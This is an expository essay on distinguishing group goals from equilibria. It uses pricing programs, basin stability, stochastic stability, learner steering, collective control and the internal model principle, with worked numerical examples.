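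A function can also keep predicting after the setting changes, and the two kinds differ here. A Lyapunov function built around the even split of cars before the shortcut opened goes up once it opens, because the cars leave that split for good. Φ keeps falling, and its lowest point gives travel times of 80 minutes with the shortcut and 65 without it. Φ is simple, an observer can fix it in advance, and it keeps predicting correctly when a road opens or closes. It also saves the observer from following 4,000 cars. But all its predictions here succeed because of the members' aims, since they follow from the rule that each program picks the quickest route for its own car.

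### Whether acting as if is enough

A defender of the goal view can reply that saying a group has a goal only ever meant that treating the group as one agent with that goal predicts its behaviour, whether the group is a company or a collective agent in Jørgensen and colleagues' sense. On this view, if treating the traffic as one agent that minimises Φ predicts the traffic, then minimising Φ is the traffic's goal, even though no driver knows about Φ.

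It is hard to see why a group's goal would have to be stored in a member, so the objection that nobody holds Φ is not decisive by itself. But the reply counts a great many things as goals. The Gunawardena Lab, a systems biology group, introduces Braess's puzzle by saying that drivers seek to minimise their travel time "much as molecules seek to minimise their free energy". A defender may be willing to say that molecules have goals. But then the answer to the official's question is no use to her, because a goal in this sense doesn't imply that anything will look for a way round her ban.

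The defender's view also has a problem on its own terms, because a single agent minimising Φ would sometimes act differently from separate agents. Suppose two ordering programs can each use an old or a new message format. Each earns £1 a day if both use the old one, £2 if both use the new one and nothing if they differ. The potential function is what each program earns. If both start with the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they stay with it. A single agent in charge of both would switch both at once. The pair therefore does not act as if it maximised this function, although each program has it as its objective. However, neither program will make a change on its own that lowers the function.

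The defender can weaken the claim to match by saying that the group is a poor optimiser that can change only one part of itself at a time. Flint's graded notion of an optimizing system allows this. But a group that pursues Φ only through changes that benefit the member who makes them is a group of agents each pursuing its own payoff, so both views lead to the same predictions in every case. The predictions differ only if members sometimes lower Φ even when doing so leaves them worse off, or change together when none of them would gain by changing alone.

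## Measuring the basin and testing for equifinality

Every asymptotically stable state has a Lyapunov function, however narrow its basin. So if the official finds one for the £30 price, she still won't know how much disturbance that price can withstand. She can measure this by experiment, but she first has to decide which kind of robustness to measure, because a market that recovers quickly from small pushes may collapse after a moderate one.

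### Speed of return and size of push

*Engineering resilience* is how quickly a system returns to its stable state after a small disturbance. *Ecological resilience* is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it shifts to a different state. The ecologist C. S. Holling, in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), illustrates the difference with African grassland. Wild herds used to graze it in short, intense bursts, which held back the most productive grasses and left room for deep-rooted ones that survive drought. Ranchers then grazed cattle there at a steady, moderate level. The productive grasses took over and yields rose, but a drought that the old mixture would have survived could now turn the grassland into scrub.

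Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, give a simple model of the Amazon in which ecological resilience falls while the speed of return doesn't change at all. Let C be the share of the land that forest covers. Trees bring rain by returning water from the soil to the air, so the forest grows only if C is above some threshold:

dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC above the threshold

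dC/dt = −xC below it

Here r is the growth rate and x is the death rate. With r = 1 and x = 0.2, cover settles at 1 − x/r, or 80%. A small gap from 80% closes at the rate r − x = 0.8 per unit of time, which doesn't depend on the threshold. In a wet climate, the threshold might be 10%, and the forest would grow back after losing nearly seven-eighths of its trees. If a drier climate raised the threshold to 70%, losing one tree in seven would turn the forest into savanna. Someone who timed the forest's recovery from small losses would see no difference between the two climates.

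*Return times and resilience* points out that a system can return quickly from a small push but slowly from one that takes it close to the unstable point at the edge of the basin, beyond which it doesn't return. An unusually slow recovery after a larger push may therefore be a warning that the edge is near. The forest model lacks this warning because growth switches off abruptly at the threshold.

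### Basin stability

Menck and colleagues define *basin stability* as the volume of a state's basin, which they read as the likelihood that the system returns after a random push, possibly a large one. In practice they estimate it as the share of sampled starts that reach the state. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, set out the procedure. You choose a probability distribution of starts, draw N of them, run the system from each until it is clear where it ends up, and count the number M that reach the state. The estimate is S = M/N, and its standard error is

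√(S(1 − S)/N)

If 450 of 500 starts return to £30, S is 0.90 and the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 0.013. The true share is very probably between 0.87 and 0.93. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula, so a market of 2,000 shops needs no more runs than a market of two, although each run may take longer.

The formula fails at the extremes. If all 500 starts return, it gives an error of zero, but about one in twenty such sets of runs would miss a rival basin that holds 0.6% of the starts. Small basins also need large samples. The official would need about 10,000 runs to measure a basin that holds 1% of the starts to within a tenth of its size.

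*Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) defines basin stability and several other measures. Here are four of these measures for the forest, with starting points spread evenly between no cover and full cover.

| Measure | What it records | Threshold 10% | Threshold 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic return time | How long a small gap takes to shrink to about 37% of its size | 1.25 | 1.25 |
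| Minimal critical shock | The smallest push that can stop the system returning | 70 points | 10 points |
| Maximal non-critical shock | The largest push from which the system can still return | 70 points | 20 points |
| Basin stability | The share of starts that return | 0.9 | 0.3 |

With the threshold at 70%, the forest can recover from a gain of 20 points but not from a loss of 11, so the direction of a disturbance matters as well as its size.

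Measures of this kind can also rank systems in opposite orders. Menck and colleagues studied how well networks of 100 oscillators (units that each repeat a cycle) stay in step. As they rewired the networks from a regular pattern towards a random one, the usual index of stability, which is based on small disturbances, steadily improved, while basin stability fell exponentially. Real power grids and neural networks are more regular than they would be if the index alone had shaped them, and Menck and colleagues conjecture that both kinds of stability did.

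A basin stability of 0.90 means the market has a 90% chance of returning to £30 after one push. If pushes are independent and the market recovers fully between them, its chance of still being at £30 after seven pushes is 0.9⁷, which is less than half. If pushes come faster than the market can recover, their effects may add up and the calculation no longer holds. *Bounding the first exit from the basin (2017)* works out how rare pushes have to be for basin stability to predict whether a system stays in its stable state.

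Rounding errors matter where basins are finely interwoven. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum with four main attractors, and some starts led to different attractors depending on how many digits the computer kept. The estimated share of starts reaching each attractor hardly changed, because errors in one direction roughly cancelled errors in the other. In a second system, where every neighbourhood of a point in one basin contains pieces of the others, the estimates varied by up to 50%. Schultz and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate at lower precision and checking that the change is smaller than the sampling error.

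### How the choice of starts changes the answer

In a simple game, each agent in a group picks one of two conventions, A or B, such as two ways of writing a date. Every agent interacts with every other agent in each round, scoring 3 for a match on A, 2 for a match on B and 0 for a mismatch. If a share p of the others choose A, then choosing A scores 3p on average and choosing B scores 2(1 − p). A is better when 3p is more than 2(1 − p), or when p is more than 40%.

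Suppose that in each round every agent picks whatever would have done best against the others' last choices. If more than 40% of agents start on A, everyone ends on A, and if fewer do, everyone ends on B. Both conventions are attractors, with A's basin covering 60% of the range of starting shares and B's covering the other 40%. But the basin stability of A depends on the distribution of starting shares, as these figures for 100 agents show.

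| How the observer draws the starts | Share that end on A | Share that end on B |
|---|---|---|
| Every number of A-users is equally likely | 60% | 40% |
| Each agent tosses a fair coin | 98% | 2% |
| Everyone uses B, then up to 30 random agents switch | 0% | 100% |
| Everyone uses A, then up to 30 random agents switch | 100% | 0% |

The coin tosses favour A because they nearly always put between 40 and 60 agents on it. In the last two rows, the observer draws starts only from near the attractor she is testing, so either convention looks perfectly robust. Almost any attractor would give the same result, so a high figure from nearby starts shows little more than that the state is stable.

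She could make the opposite error and define the target too broadly. If she took the group's goal to be "everyone uses the same convention", every start in the table would reach it and its basin stability would be 100%. That target is as uninformative as "somewhere between £10 and £50" was for the kettle price. When she reports a share, she should therefore say which end states would have counted as a miss and how many runs reached one.

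The choice of variables to disturb matters as much as the choice of starting states. Suppose each agent replies to the average of the last four rounds instead of the last one. The group is on A, and an observer forces everyone to use B for one round. The agents' records are still 75% A, so they all go back to A. The same happens after two forced rounds. After three, the records are only 25% A, and the group stays on B for good. An observer who disturbed only the visible choices, and for only one round, would never find the edge of A's basin. For the kettle shops, she would have to vary the programs' stored sales figures as well as their prices.

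Cool and colleagues also point out that one kind of disturbance reaches only part of a basin, so a simulated creature that survives it may not survive another kind. They blocked a small patch at each point of a creature's body in turn. The creature's shape distorted most and recovered slowest when the patch was close to a place where a block killed the creature.

Studies of power grids often use a deliberately narrow sample. *Ambient Forcing* (2022) describes *single-node basin stability*, in which the observer changes the variables of one member and leaves the rest at the operating point. This suits an operator who worries about one power station failing. In the convention game, single-node basin stability would be 100% for both A and B.

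She may also be unsure of the rules, such as what a kettle costs each shop. *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch (2016)* handles this by drawing some of the system's parameters at random along with the starting states. A low result could then mean either that the price is fragile or that many of the sampled rules don't lead to £30 at all.

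Returning to the stable state may not be enough, because a price war could bankrupt one of the shops before prices recover. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems (2015)* counts only the runs that never leave an acceptable region, whereas basin stability also counts runs that leave it and come back.

### Groups with many members

Basins can have strange shapes when the state has thousands of variables. For example, 1,000 clock hands in a ring, each pulled towards the angles of its two neighbours, can settle with all hands aligned or in a twisted state, where the angle makes one or more full turns around the ring. In *The tentacles landscape*, Groisman (2026) proves how far each basin reaches, measuring a push by the square root of the sum of the squared angles in radians. The nearest edge of the aligned state's basin is π/√2, or about 2.2, away, regardless of the number of hands.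 Turning two neighbouring hands a quarter-turn in opposite directions, so that they point opposite ways, reaches this edge. In a random direction, the typical distance to the edge is about (π/2)√(n/log n) when the number of hands, n, is large. For 1,000 hands, that is about 19, which turns a typical hand by roughly 34 degrees.

So the ring recovers from a moderate disturbance to every hand, but not from turning two neighbours a little over a quarter-turn. Only about 4% of random starts lead to the aligned state. *Basins of Attraction* (2025) reports that, for a ring of this kind, most of that 4% lies in long, thin arms that extend far from the aligned state. A straight line that leaves such a basin re-enters it repeatedly further on, which *Basins with tentacles* (2021) treats as the defining feature of these shapes.

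*Rare but stable (2026)* studies oscillators that move about as they synchronise, and finds that the basins of certain rare states have no arms, only a compact core around the state. The test for arms is to give the system increasingly large pushes, up to the scale of random starts, and record the share of returns at each size. If the share stays above zero for very large pushes, the basin has arms. For these rare states, the share falls to zero. An official with 2,000 pricing programs would need to test both small changes to all of them and large changes to a few, because the results of one test wouldn't predict the results of the other.

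### Rare mistakes and the long run

In the convention game, a group that starts on B stays there forever unless agents occasionally make mistakes, even though everyone would earn more on A. A state is *stochastically stable* if the share of time that the population spends in it stays above zero as the rate of mistakes shrinks towards zero. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced this concept in 1990. In 1993, Mailath, Kandori and Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young, in separate work, used it to predict which of several equilibria a population will occupy.

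Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance per round of picking the worse option by mistake. If everyone is on B, four simultaneous mistakes are enough to switch the group to A, because the other six agents then see four of their nine partners using A, which is more than 40%. Switching the group from A to B takes seven mistakes. Four or more mistakes happen about once in 970 rounds, and seven or more about once in 12 million, so the group spends less than one round in 10,000 on B. That share falls as the mistake rate falls, so only A is stochastically stable.

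No agent aims at A on the group's behalf, although the group seems to pursue it. The group returns to A after any disturbance, even one that leaves it well inside B's basin, and then stays there. An agent on A is as likely to slip to B as an agent on B is to slip to A. The group ends up on A only because moving from B to A takes fewer slips than moving from A to B. For two conventions, the calculation always reduces to a comparison of this kind, as *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games (2026)* shows for risk-sensitive agents.

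The "long run" can also be extremely long. With 100 agents and the same 5% rate, the group needs about 40 simultaneous mistakes to leave B, and the average wait is over 10²⁵ rounds. At one round per second, that is far longer than the age of the universe. A population that starts on B may therefore stay there for any period the official could care about.

Rare mistakes do not always lead a group to the convention that is better for everyone. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) gives a game in which two agents who both choose option 1 get 8 each, and two who both choose option 2 get 6 each. If they differ, the one who chose option 2 gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Option 1 pays better only when more than 60% of the others choose it, so option 2 has the wider basin. With equal mistake rates, the population spends nearly all its time on option 2, where everyone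 earns less. Option 2 is the *risk-dominant* choice, meaning that it pays better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either option. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that the link between stochastic stability and risk dominance holds for a wide range of learning rules.

Bergin and Lipman then question the assumption of equal mistake rates. If mistakes are really experiments, agents would have little reason to experiment when they are already earning the highest payoff in the game. If the rate is 5% when most agents are on option 2 but 0.25% when most are on option 1, a large population spends nearly all its time on option 1. Option 1 still has the smaller basin, but the population rarely leaves it. They prove that, with suitably chosen mistake rates, any long-run outcome of the process without mistakes can be the long-run outcome with them. This requires one rate to shrink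 faster than the other, since a fixed ratio between them changes nothing in the limit. So an observer can't infer the long-run outcome from the width of the basins unless she knows how often agents err in each state.

The way agents meet also matters. *Long-run behavior of games with many players* describes a model in which agents play random partners. With a fixed population size, the more efficient convention is stochastically stable as mistakes become rarer. But if the rate of mistakes is held at a low level, a large enough population spends most of its time on the risk-dominant convention.

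*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) applies stochastic stability to simulated farms run by language models. Each farm has to trade with another to make beer, then splits its beer between humans and its own expansion. Farms that give less to humans grow faster, so selfish farms spread. One norm, given to farms as written principles, tells them to share and to trade only with farms that hold the same principles. Where nearly every farm holds this norm, a rare selfish farm finds no partners and dies out, so the norm is an attractor. But when its holders are in a minority, they refuse most trades. This makes the norm's basin smaller than that of selfishness, and the norm is not stochastically stable. In Chassang's simulations, sharing lasted longer under this norm than under simple altruism, then collapsed steeply once selfish farms became established. A more pragmatic norm, which tells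 farms to share and enforce only when its holders form a large majority, is stochastically stable in his analysis and kept sharing higher for longer in the simulation.

Nearly every farm began with sharing written into its principles, but the population still moved away from sharing. So even when every member holds the same goal, the basin for the outcome they want may not be wide.

### What a wide basin says about goals

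If 500 starts across the range all lead to £30, the official can predict the price without knowing its history and rule out an accident in the first week as the explanation. But she can't infer a goal from this, because £22 has a basin stability of 100% under the £11 formula for any distribution of starts.

A narrow basin doesn't rule out a goal either. A chess program aims at checkmate but will fail to reach it from most positions against a much stronger opponent. A thermostat with a small heater keeps a room at 20 degrees only in mild weather. In both cases the width of the basin mostly reflects how capable the system is and how hard its surroundings are. Width also describes the system under only one set of rules in one setting, while evidence of a goal should come from what the system does when some of its usual means are missing.

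### Two senses of equifinality

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy popularized the term *equifinality* in *General System Theory* (1968). Cool and colleagues, who cite him, define it as many different initial conditions leading to the same final state. People also use the word for reaching the same end by different means, and the two senses need separate tests. Either satisfies Braithwaite's condition of plasticity.

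A *contraction mapping* is a rule that, at every step, brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed factor. It has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from every start. The £11 formula is a contraction because it halves the distance from £22 every day. Perdomo and colleagues' retraining loop is also one when the feedback is weak enough. The formula passes any test that uses different starts, since shops that begin at £10 rise towards £22 and shops that begin at £40 fall towards it. The paths differ, but the same rule produces every step of both.

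To test the other sense, suppose the official blocks the feed that shows each program the other's price, so each keeps using the last price it saw. If both shops were charging £30 when the feed stopped, each then charges £11 plus half of £30, which is £26. Both stay at £26 because the programs have no other way to reach £22.

The observer also has to say which variables should end up the same. After a disturbance, Cool and colleagues' creatures recover their shape but often travel in a new direction. The researchers call this *partial equifinality*, because only the shape is equifinal. Two shops might return to the same combined profit with different prices. This would be a success if the official had named the profit as the target, but not if she had named £30.

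### Blocking the route in use

To test for different means, the official first lists the routes by which each kettle shop's program might learn about the other shop's price cuts, such as the posted price, a fall in its own sales, or a price-comparison site. She checks the logs to see which inputs each program reads, then changes them one at a time in a copy of the market to see which affect prices. Suppose only the posted price does. She also has to check that some other route could work, for example by giving a copy of the programs only their own sales figures and training them until they settle. If no other route could lead to £30, the programs' failure to return to that price after she blocks the posted price would show only that they lack the means.

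She then blocks the posted price, confirms that the block holds, and waits for a period she fixed in advance. If the price comes back, she repeats the one-at-a-time changes to find which input now drives it. She needs many copies for this, as she does for basin stability. If 45 of 50 copies return, the share that returns is 0.90, with a standard error of about 0.04.

| What happens after the block | What it suggests |
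|---|---|
| Prices settle elsewhere, although another route was open | One mechanism produced the state, however wide its basin |
| Prices return through an input that already affected them | Two mechanisms were running in parallel |
| Prices return through an input that had no effect before | The group reached the same end by a new means |
| Prices return although every listed route is shut | The list is incomplete, or something outside the programs sets the price |

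The second row is easy to confuse with the third. Suppose each program charges £11 plus half of an estimate, and the estimate is the average of the posted price and a figure calculated from the program's own sales. If the official blocks the posted price, each program uses the sales figure alone and the shops still return to £22. They have not found a new route to £22, because the sales figure was already affecting prices before the block.

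A program passes the test if it ignores its sales until the feed stops, then switches to the sales figure because a programmer wrote that instruction. A defender of the equilibrium view can fairly answer that this fallback was part of the rules from the start, so anyone who had read the code would have predicted the return. The official can block the sales figure too, leaving the program nothing to switch to. But a program that is still learning could start using something nobody listed, such as how quickly the other shop's stock runs down. With such a program, she has to check the logs again after every block, because her original list may no longer be complete.

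## What each view predicts when someone intervenes

The official can disturb the kettle market in other ways besides blocking a route. She can *push* it, moving the state once and then letting go, as when she forces one shop down to £25 for a day. She can make a *load change*, which alters a lasting condition, for example by putting a £4 tax on every kettle. Or she can make a *removal*, taking a member out of the group. The two views agree about some of these interventions and disagree about others.

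| Intervention | Equilibrium view | Goal view |
|---|---|---|
| Small push: one shop charges £29 for a day | The price returns to £30 if £30 is an attractor | The price returns to £30 |
| Large push: one shop charges £15 for a month | The price goes wherever the basin it has landed in leads, and stays there | The price returns to £30 if the programs have any means of getting back |
| Load change: a £4 tax on each kettle | The price moves to the point where the same rules now come to rest | The price stays at £30, and the programs change something else to keep it there |
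| Removal: one shop closes | The other shop's price settles where its own rule leads | The other program does what it can to keep £30 by itself |
| Blocked route: neither program can read the other's price | The price leaves £30 for good if it depended on that route | The price returns by a route that had no effect before |
| Joint change: both shops start charging £24 on the same day | The price may stay at £24 if neither program gains by moving alone | Both prices climb back, even if the first program to move loses money for a while |

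The first row can't distinguish between the views, for the reason given at the start. The third row can do so only if the official has named the right variable. If the pair's goal were a margin of £16 over a cost of £14, the tax would raise the price to £34, and she would wrongly conclude that the pair was not defending any goal. A later section covers push experiments that researchers have run on pricing programs.

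### One agent at a time

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, but two agents who change together may both gain. The two ordering programs from an earlier section each earn £1 a day when both use the old message format and £2 when both use the new one. If the official moves only one program to the new format, that program earns nothing and has reason to go back. If she moves both on the same day, each earns £2 and neither goes back. In 1959 Robert Aumann defined a stricter condition, the *strong equilibrium*, under which no group of players can all gain by switching together. Using the old format is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because both programs gain if they switch together.

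In a larger population, it is useful to know how many agents have to move before the rest follow. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, work this out for agents who differ only in their attitude to risk. Two agents who both choose A get 4 each, and two who both choose B get 2 each. If they choose differently, the one on B gets 3 and the one on A gets nothing, so A is the riskier choice. In their example, 30% of the agents like risk and 70% dislike it. In a population of 100, the risk-seekers prefer A as soon as 3 agents are using it, while the risk-averse agents prefer it only once 88 are.

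This population has three stable states: everyone on A, everyone on B, or the 30 risk-seekers on A and the other 70 on B. The paper's formulas give the smallest number of agents who must switch against their own preference to move the population from one state to another.

| From | To | Agents who must switch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on B | The split | 3 |
| The split | Everyone on B | 28 |
| Everyone on A | The split | 13 |
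| The split | Everyone on A | 58 |

The split is the easiest state to enter and the hardest to leave, so as mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time there. But the average payoff in the split is 1.97, compared with 2 when everyone uses B and 4 when everyone uses A, and every agent would be better off if everyone used A. If resistance to joint changes were a sign of a goal, this group's goal would be the stable state with the lowest average payoff.

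Mohammadi and colleagues also ask what a planner could do by changing some agents' attitudes for good. By their criterion, a planner who made risk-averse agents as risk-seeking as the other 30 would have to convert 46 of the 70 before A became the long-run outcome. Making the converted agents even keener on risk would not reduce that number, because the unconverted agents would still wait for 88 users of A. (Committed minorities, who never change their choice, are a different case, and a later section describes them among language models.)

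### Steering learners to another equilibrium

Even if the official cannot move many agents at once, she may be able to make a different equilibrium attractive to each of them. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches the players and can pay them but not fine them. The mediator assumes only that the players have low regret, in the sense used earlier for retraining.

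Their method for simple games fits the ordering programs. Each day the mediator pays a program 10p for using the new format, plus £2 if the other program used the old one. If its partner uses the old format, a program now earns £2.10 with the new format and £1 with the old one. If its partner uses the new format, it earns £2.10 with the new format and nothing with the old one. The new format is better whatever the partner does, so both programs move to it. Once they have moved, the mediator pays each program only the 10p a day.

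With a suitably small bonus, the average payment per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, but slowly. Making the guaranteed average ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. Zhang and his co-authors also prove that no fixed total budget is enough, by constructing players who have low regret but still play the worse equilibrium in all but finitely many rounds. Many real programs would be easier to steer, because once both use the new format, neither gains by leaving it, with or without the 10p.

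The official can also test the two views by stopping the payments and seeing what the programs do. On the equilibrium view, the programs stay in the state the payments moved them to, provided that state is also stable. If the old format was the pair's goal, they should return to it.

Sometimes a player can steer the others without paying them. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) studies a player that chooses its moves freely against a learner that keeps a running total of what each option would have earned and favours the option with the highest total. The replicator dynamic is one such learning rule. The player can steer a single learner to any mix that gives every option some probability if and only if two conditions hold. First, some mix of all the player's own options must leave the learner indifferent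 between its options. Second, the player must be able to tilt the learner's payoffs in every direction by departing from that mix.

Matching pennies meets both conditions. Suppose the learner wants to match and plays heads 20% of the time. If the controller plays heads 75% of the time, the learner's probability of heads rises to 80% after about 2.8 units of time. If the controller then switches to fifty-fifty, the learner becomes indifferent and its probability of heads stays at 80%. A prisoner's dilemma fails the first condition because defecting gives the learner a higher payoff whatever the controller does. No mix makes the learner indifferent, and the controller can't lead it towards cooperation. For several learners at once, the paper's conditions are sufficient for control but may not be necessary.

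Other work changes how the agents learn. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026), agents take into account how their own behaviour will affect what their peers learn. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents reached cooperation in 32–37% of runs, compared with 8% for ordinary learners. The method then phases out this opponent-awareness, and ordinary learning keeps the agents in the basin they have entered. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) studies programs that train by playing themselves and are penalized for straying from a reference policy. The designer's choice of reference determines which of many equally good equilibria the program reaches. An official who finds that two programs always reach the same equilibrium should therefore check whether somebody chose it through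 a training setting.

If a group is easy to steer, that is some evidence against the goal view, but it is not conclusive, because people with goals also change course when paid to. Changing the load is a more exact test, which is easiest to see in the simplest systems.

### Three cellars at ten degrees

Imagine three wine cellars, each at 10 degrees. Let x be the temperature inside, d the temperature outside, and measure time in hours.

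(a) The first cellar has no equipment, and its temperature drifts towards the outside temperature:

x′ = d − x

With d = 10, the cellar stays at 10. If a stove warms it to 13, it cools back to 10 once the stove is off. If the weather changes and d becomes 14, the cellar warms to 14 and stays there.

(b) The second cellar has one unit that can heat or chill. Its output is u, which is negative when it chills:

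x′ = d + u − x

u′ = g(10 − x)

The unit keeps increasing its cooling while the cellar is above 10 degrees and its heating while the cellar is below 10. The gain g, which sets how quickly the unit reacts, is 0.25 in these examples. When d rises to 14, the temperature climbs to 12.9 after two hours, then falls to within 0.3 degrees of 10 after ten hours. The output settles at u = −4, which exactly cancels the extra warmth outside.

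(c) The third cellar has a heater with its thermostat at 14 and a chiller with its thermostat at 6, with equal gains:

x′ = d + u₁ + u₂ − x

u₁′ = g(14 − x)

u₂′ = g(6 − x)

Adding the last two lines gives (u₁ + u₂)′ = 2g(10 − x), so the combined output stops changing only when the cellar is at 10. Together, the two machines behave like one unit set to 10 with twice the gain. When d rises to 14, the cellar peaks at 12.6 and returns to 10, so the two machines keep it slightly closer to 10 than the single unit does.

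| Cellar | Somebody warms it to 13 once | Outside rises to 14 for good | A machine goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No equipment | Back to 10 | 14 | No machine to lose |
| (b) One unit set to 10 | Back to 10, after a dip to 9.6 | 10 | Follows the outside temperature |
| (c) Heater set to 14, chiller set to 6 | Back to 10, after a dip to 9.4 | 10 | 6 without the heater, 14 without the chiller |

At 10 degrees, neither machine in the third cellar has reached its target temperature, so each hour the heater increases its heating by one degree's worth and the chiller increases its cooling by the same amount. After 20 hours, the heater is supplying 20 degrees of warmth and the chiller 20 degrees of cold, but the thermometer still reads 10. If the heater breaks down at that point, the temperature falls to about −6 within two and a half hours, then rises to 6 as the chiller eases off.

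Real machines have limits. If the heater can supply no more than 20 degrees and the chiller can go further, the chiller overpowers the heater after 20 hours and the cellar cools to 6. If both reach their limits together, the cellar stays at 10, but nothing is regulating it any more. Its temperature follows the outside temperature between 6 and 14, like the bare cellar's, and a machine responds only outside that range. An official who tested the cellar in its first week and again in its second could get opposite results.

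The sociologist Kent McClelland studied cases like this, in which several control systems act on the same variable at once, and called them *collective control*. He argued that much of the stability of social life comes from collective control, including where people disagree about what they want. The variable settles at a *virtual* reference level, which acts like a target although no member holds it. This level depends on the members' gains as well as their targets. If the heater in the third cellar had three times the chiller's gain, the temperature would settle at 12. IAPCT (2023), a book from the International Association for Perceptual Control Theory, calls the combined effect of many such systems a "Giant Virtual Controller".

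Members who share a target don't have to oppose each other to maintain it. A message in Closed Loop (1993), a collection from a mailing list in which McClelland took part, gives the example of grammar. People adopt the standard of "correct" grammar because it helps them communicate with others who do the same. Someone who adopts a different standard is harder to understand, but nobody has to oppose anyone else to maintain the common one. Each member holds the value that the group maintains, whereas in the third cellar, removing one member shows that nobody held it.

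### Powers's test for a controlled variable

McClelland's work builds on the ideas of William Powers, a control engineer who thought that organisms act to control what they perceive. Powers distinguished control from equilibrium by what happens under a lasting disturbance. A marble in a steady wind comes to rest partway up the bowl, where the slope pushes back as hard as the wind, and it returns to the bottom only when the wind stops. A control system uses its own energy to oppose the disturbance while it lasts, so the variable it controls hardly moves. The first cellar behaves like the marble and the second like a control system.

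Powers (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, describes a control loop as having two independent variables, the reference signal and the disturbance. In the second cellar, these are the thermostat setting of 10 and the outside temperature. Turning the thermostat to 12 changes the temperature inside. A change in the weather changes the output, which always settles at 10 − d, but not the temperature inside. Outside influences on such a system are easy to misread. An article in The Psychologist argues that a sugary meal is better understood as a disturbance to the blood sugar level the body is controlling than as a stimulus that triggers a response.

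Powers's test for finding out what a system controls follows from this:

1. Name a variable that the system might be controlling.
2. Work out how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable moves about that far, drop the guess and try another.
4. If it moves much less, find what is cancelling the disturbance and check that the system's own output is doing it.
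5. Check that the system can sense the variable, for instance by blocking the sense and seeing whether control fails.

Powers used to demonstrate this with two rubber bands knotted together. A volunteer holds one end and tries to keep the knot over a dot while Powers pulls the other end around. The knot stays nearly still and the volunteer's hand mirrors every pull. The volunteer doesn't need to know what the disturbance is. In an exchange that Powers answers in *Devil's Advocate* (1993), Greg Williams notes that someone tracking a cursor only has to see it moving away from the target.

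For the kettle shops, the tax is the disturbance. Under the £11 formula, a £4 rise in costs raises each shop's most profitable reply by £2, and the price settles at £26 instead of £22. That is the full change the members' rules imply, so nothing is controlling the price. If the real programs kept the price at £30 after the tax, the official would go on to the fourth step. She might find that neither program reads its own costs, in which case nothing opposed the tax, because it had no way to affect the price. To learn anything from the test, she would have to find a disturbance that does move prices when nothing resists it.

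The second step is the hardest, since it requires knowing how the variable would behave without the control. A variable can stay nearly still without being controlled, as a stiff spring does under a load. If the first cellar followed x′ = 100(10 − x) + (d − 10), a rise of 4 degrees outside would move x by only 0.04, and an observer who expected a rise of 4 would report excellent control. The fourth and fifth steps are meant to catch such cases, and they require looking at the mechanism. This is difficult in software, because a term in an update rule can be read equally well as a spring or as a sensor with an output.

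### What a perfect regulator must contain

The official might hope to infer something about a system's insides from how well it regulates. Control theory has a result of this kind, the *internal model principle*. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved it for linear systems that must keep regulating perfectly when their parameters change slightly. Any such regulator needs feedback from the variable it regulates and, inside the feedback loop, a model of the process that generates the disturbances and targets. Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, extended this to some weakly nonlinear systems facing sudden, lasting changes.

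In the second cellar, the unit's "model" of the disturbance is a rule that both follow. The disturbance is a constant outside temperature of unknown size, so its rule is "stay the same". When the error is zero, u′ = 0, so the unit's output also stays the same.

Other designs lack either feedback or an internal model. A chiller that someone sets to a constant output of −4 has no feedback. It keeps the cellar at 10 while d is 14, but if it loses a tenth of its power, the cellar drifts to 10.4. The unit would instead raise its output until the cellar was back at 10. A chiller with output 9(10 − x) has feedback but no internal model. Its output is zero when the cellar is at 10, so it can't hold the cellar there when d is 14, and the cellar settles at 10.4 too.

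The unit fully corrects only the disturbances its model matches. If the outside temperature rises by a tenth of a degree every hour, the unit lags and the cellar settles 0.4 of a degree too warm. To remove this error, the unit needs a second stage that adjusts how fast the output changes, because its model must now match a disturbance that keeps rising at the same rate.

*The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a version for any system with finitely many states. Its theorem assumes that the whole system, surroundings included, always settles into a set of states that the surroundings alone determine, and that regulation there is perfect. It also assumes that the controller reacts to outside signals only when the variable is off target, and that the controller's states are enough to tell the states of its surroundings apart. The controller's behaviour on target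 must then be a faithful copy of the surroundings' behaviour. In the second cellar, each outside temperature goes with exactly one output, 10 − d, so someone could work out the outside temperature from the unit's output.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) questions some of these assumptions. A controller that has to keep a noisy variable within a margin must react all the time, even when the variable is on target, so it doesn't meet the condition about outside signals. The paper also finds it hard to justify the assumption that each state of the surroundings goes with exactly one state of the whole system. It adds that the "model" is a map that a designer or theorist draws between two systems from outside, and this map needn't correspond to any part of the controller that works as a model.

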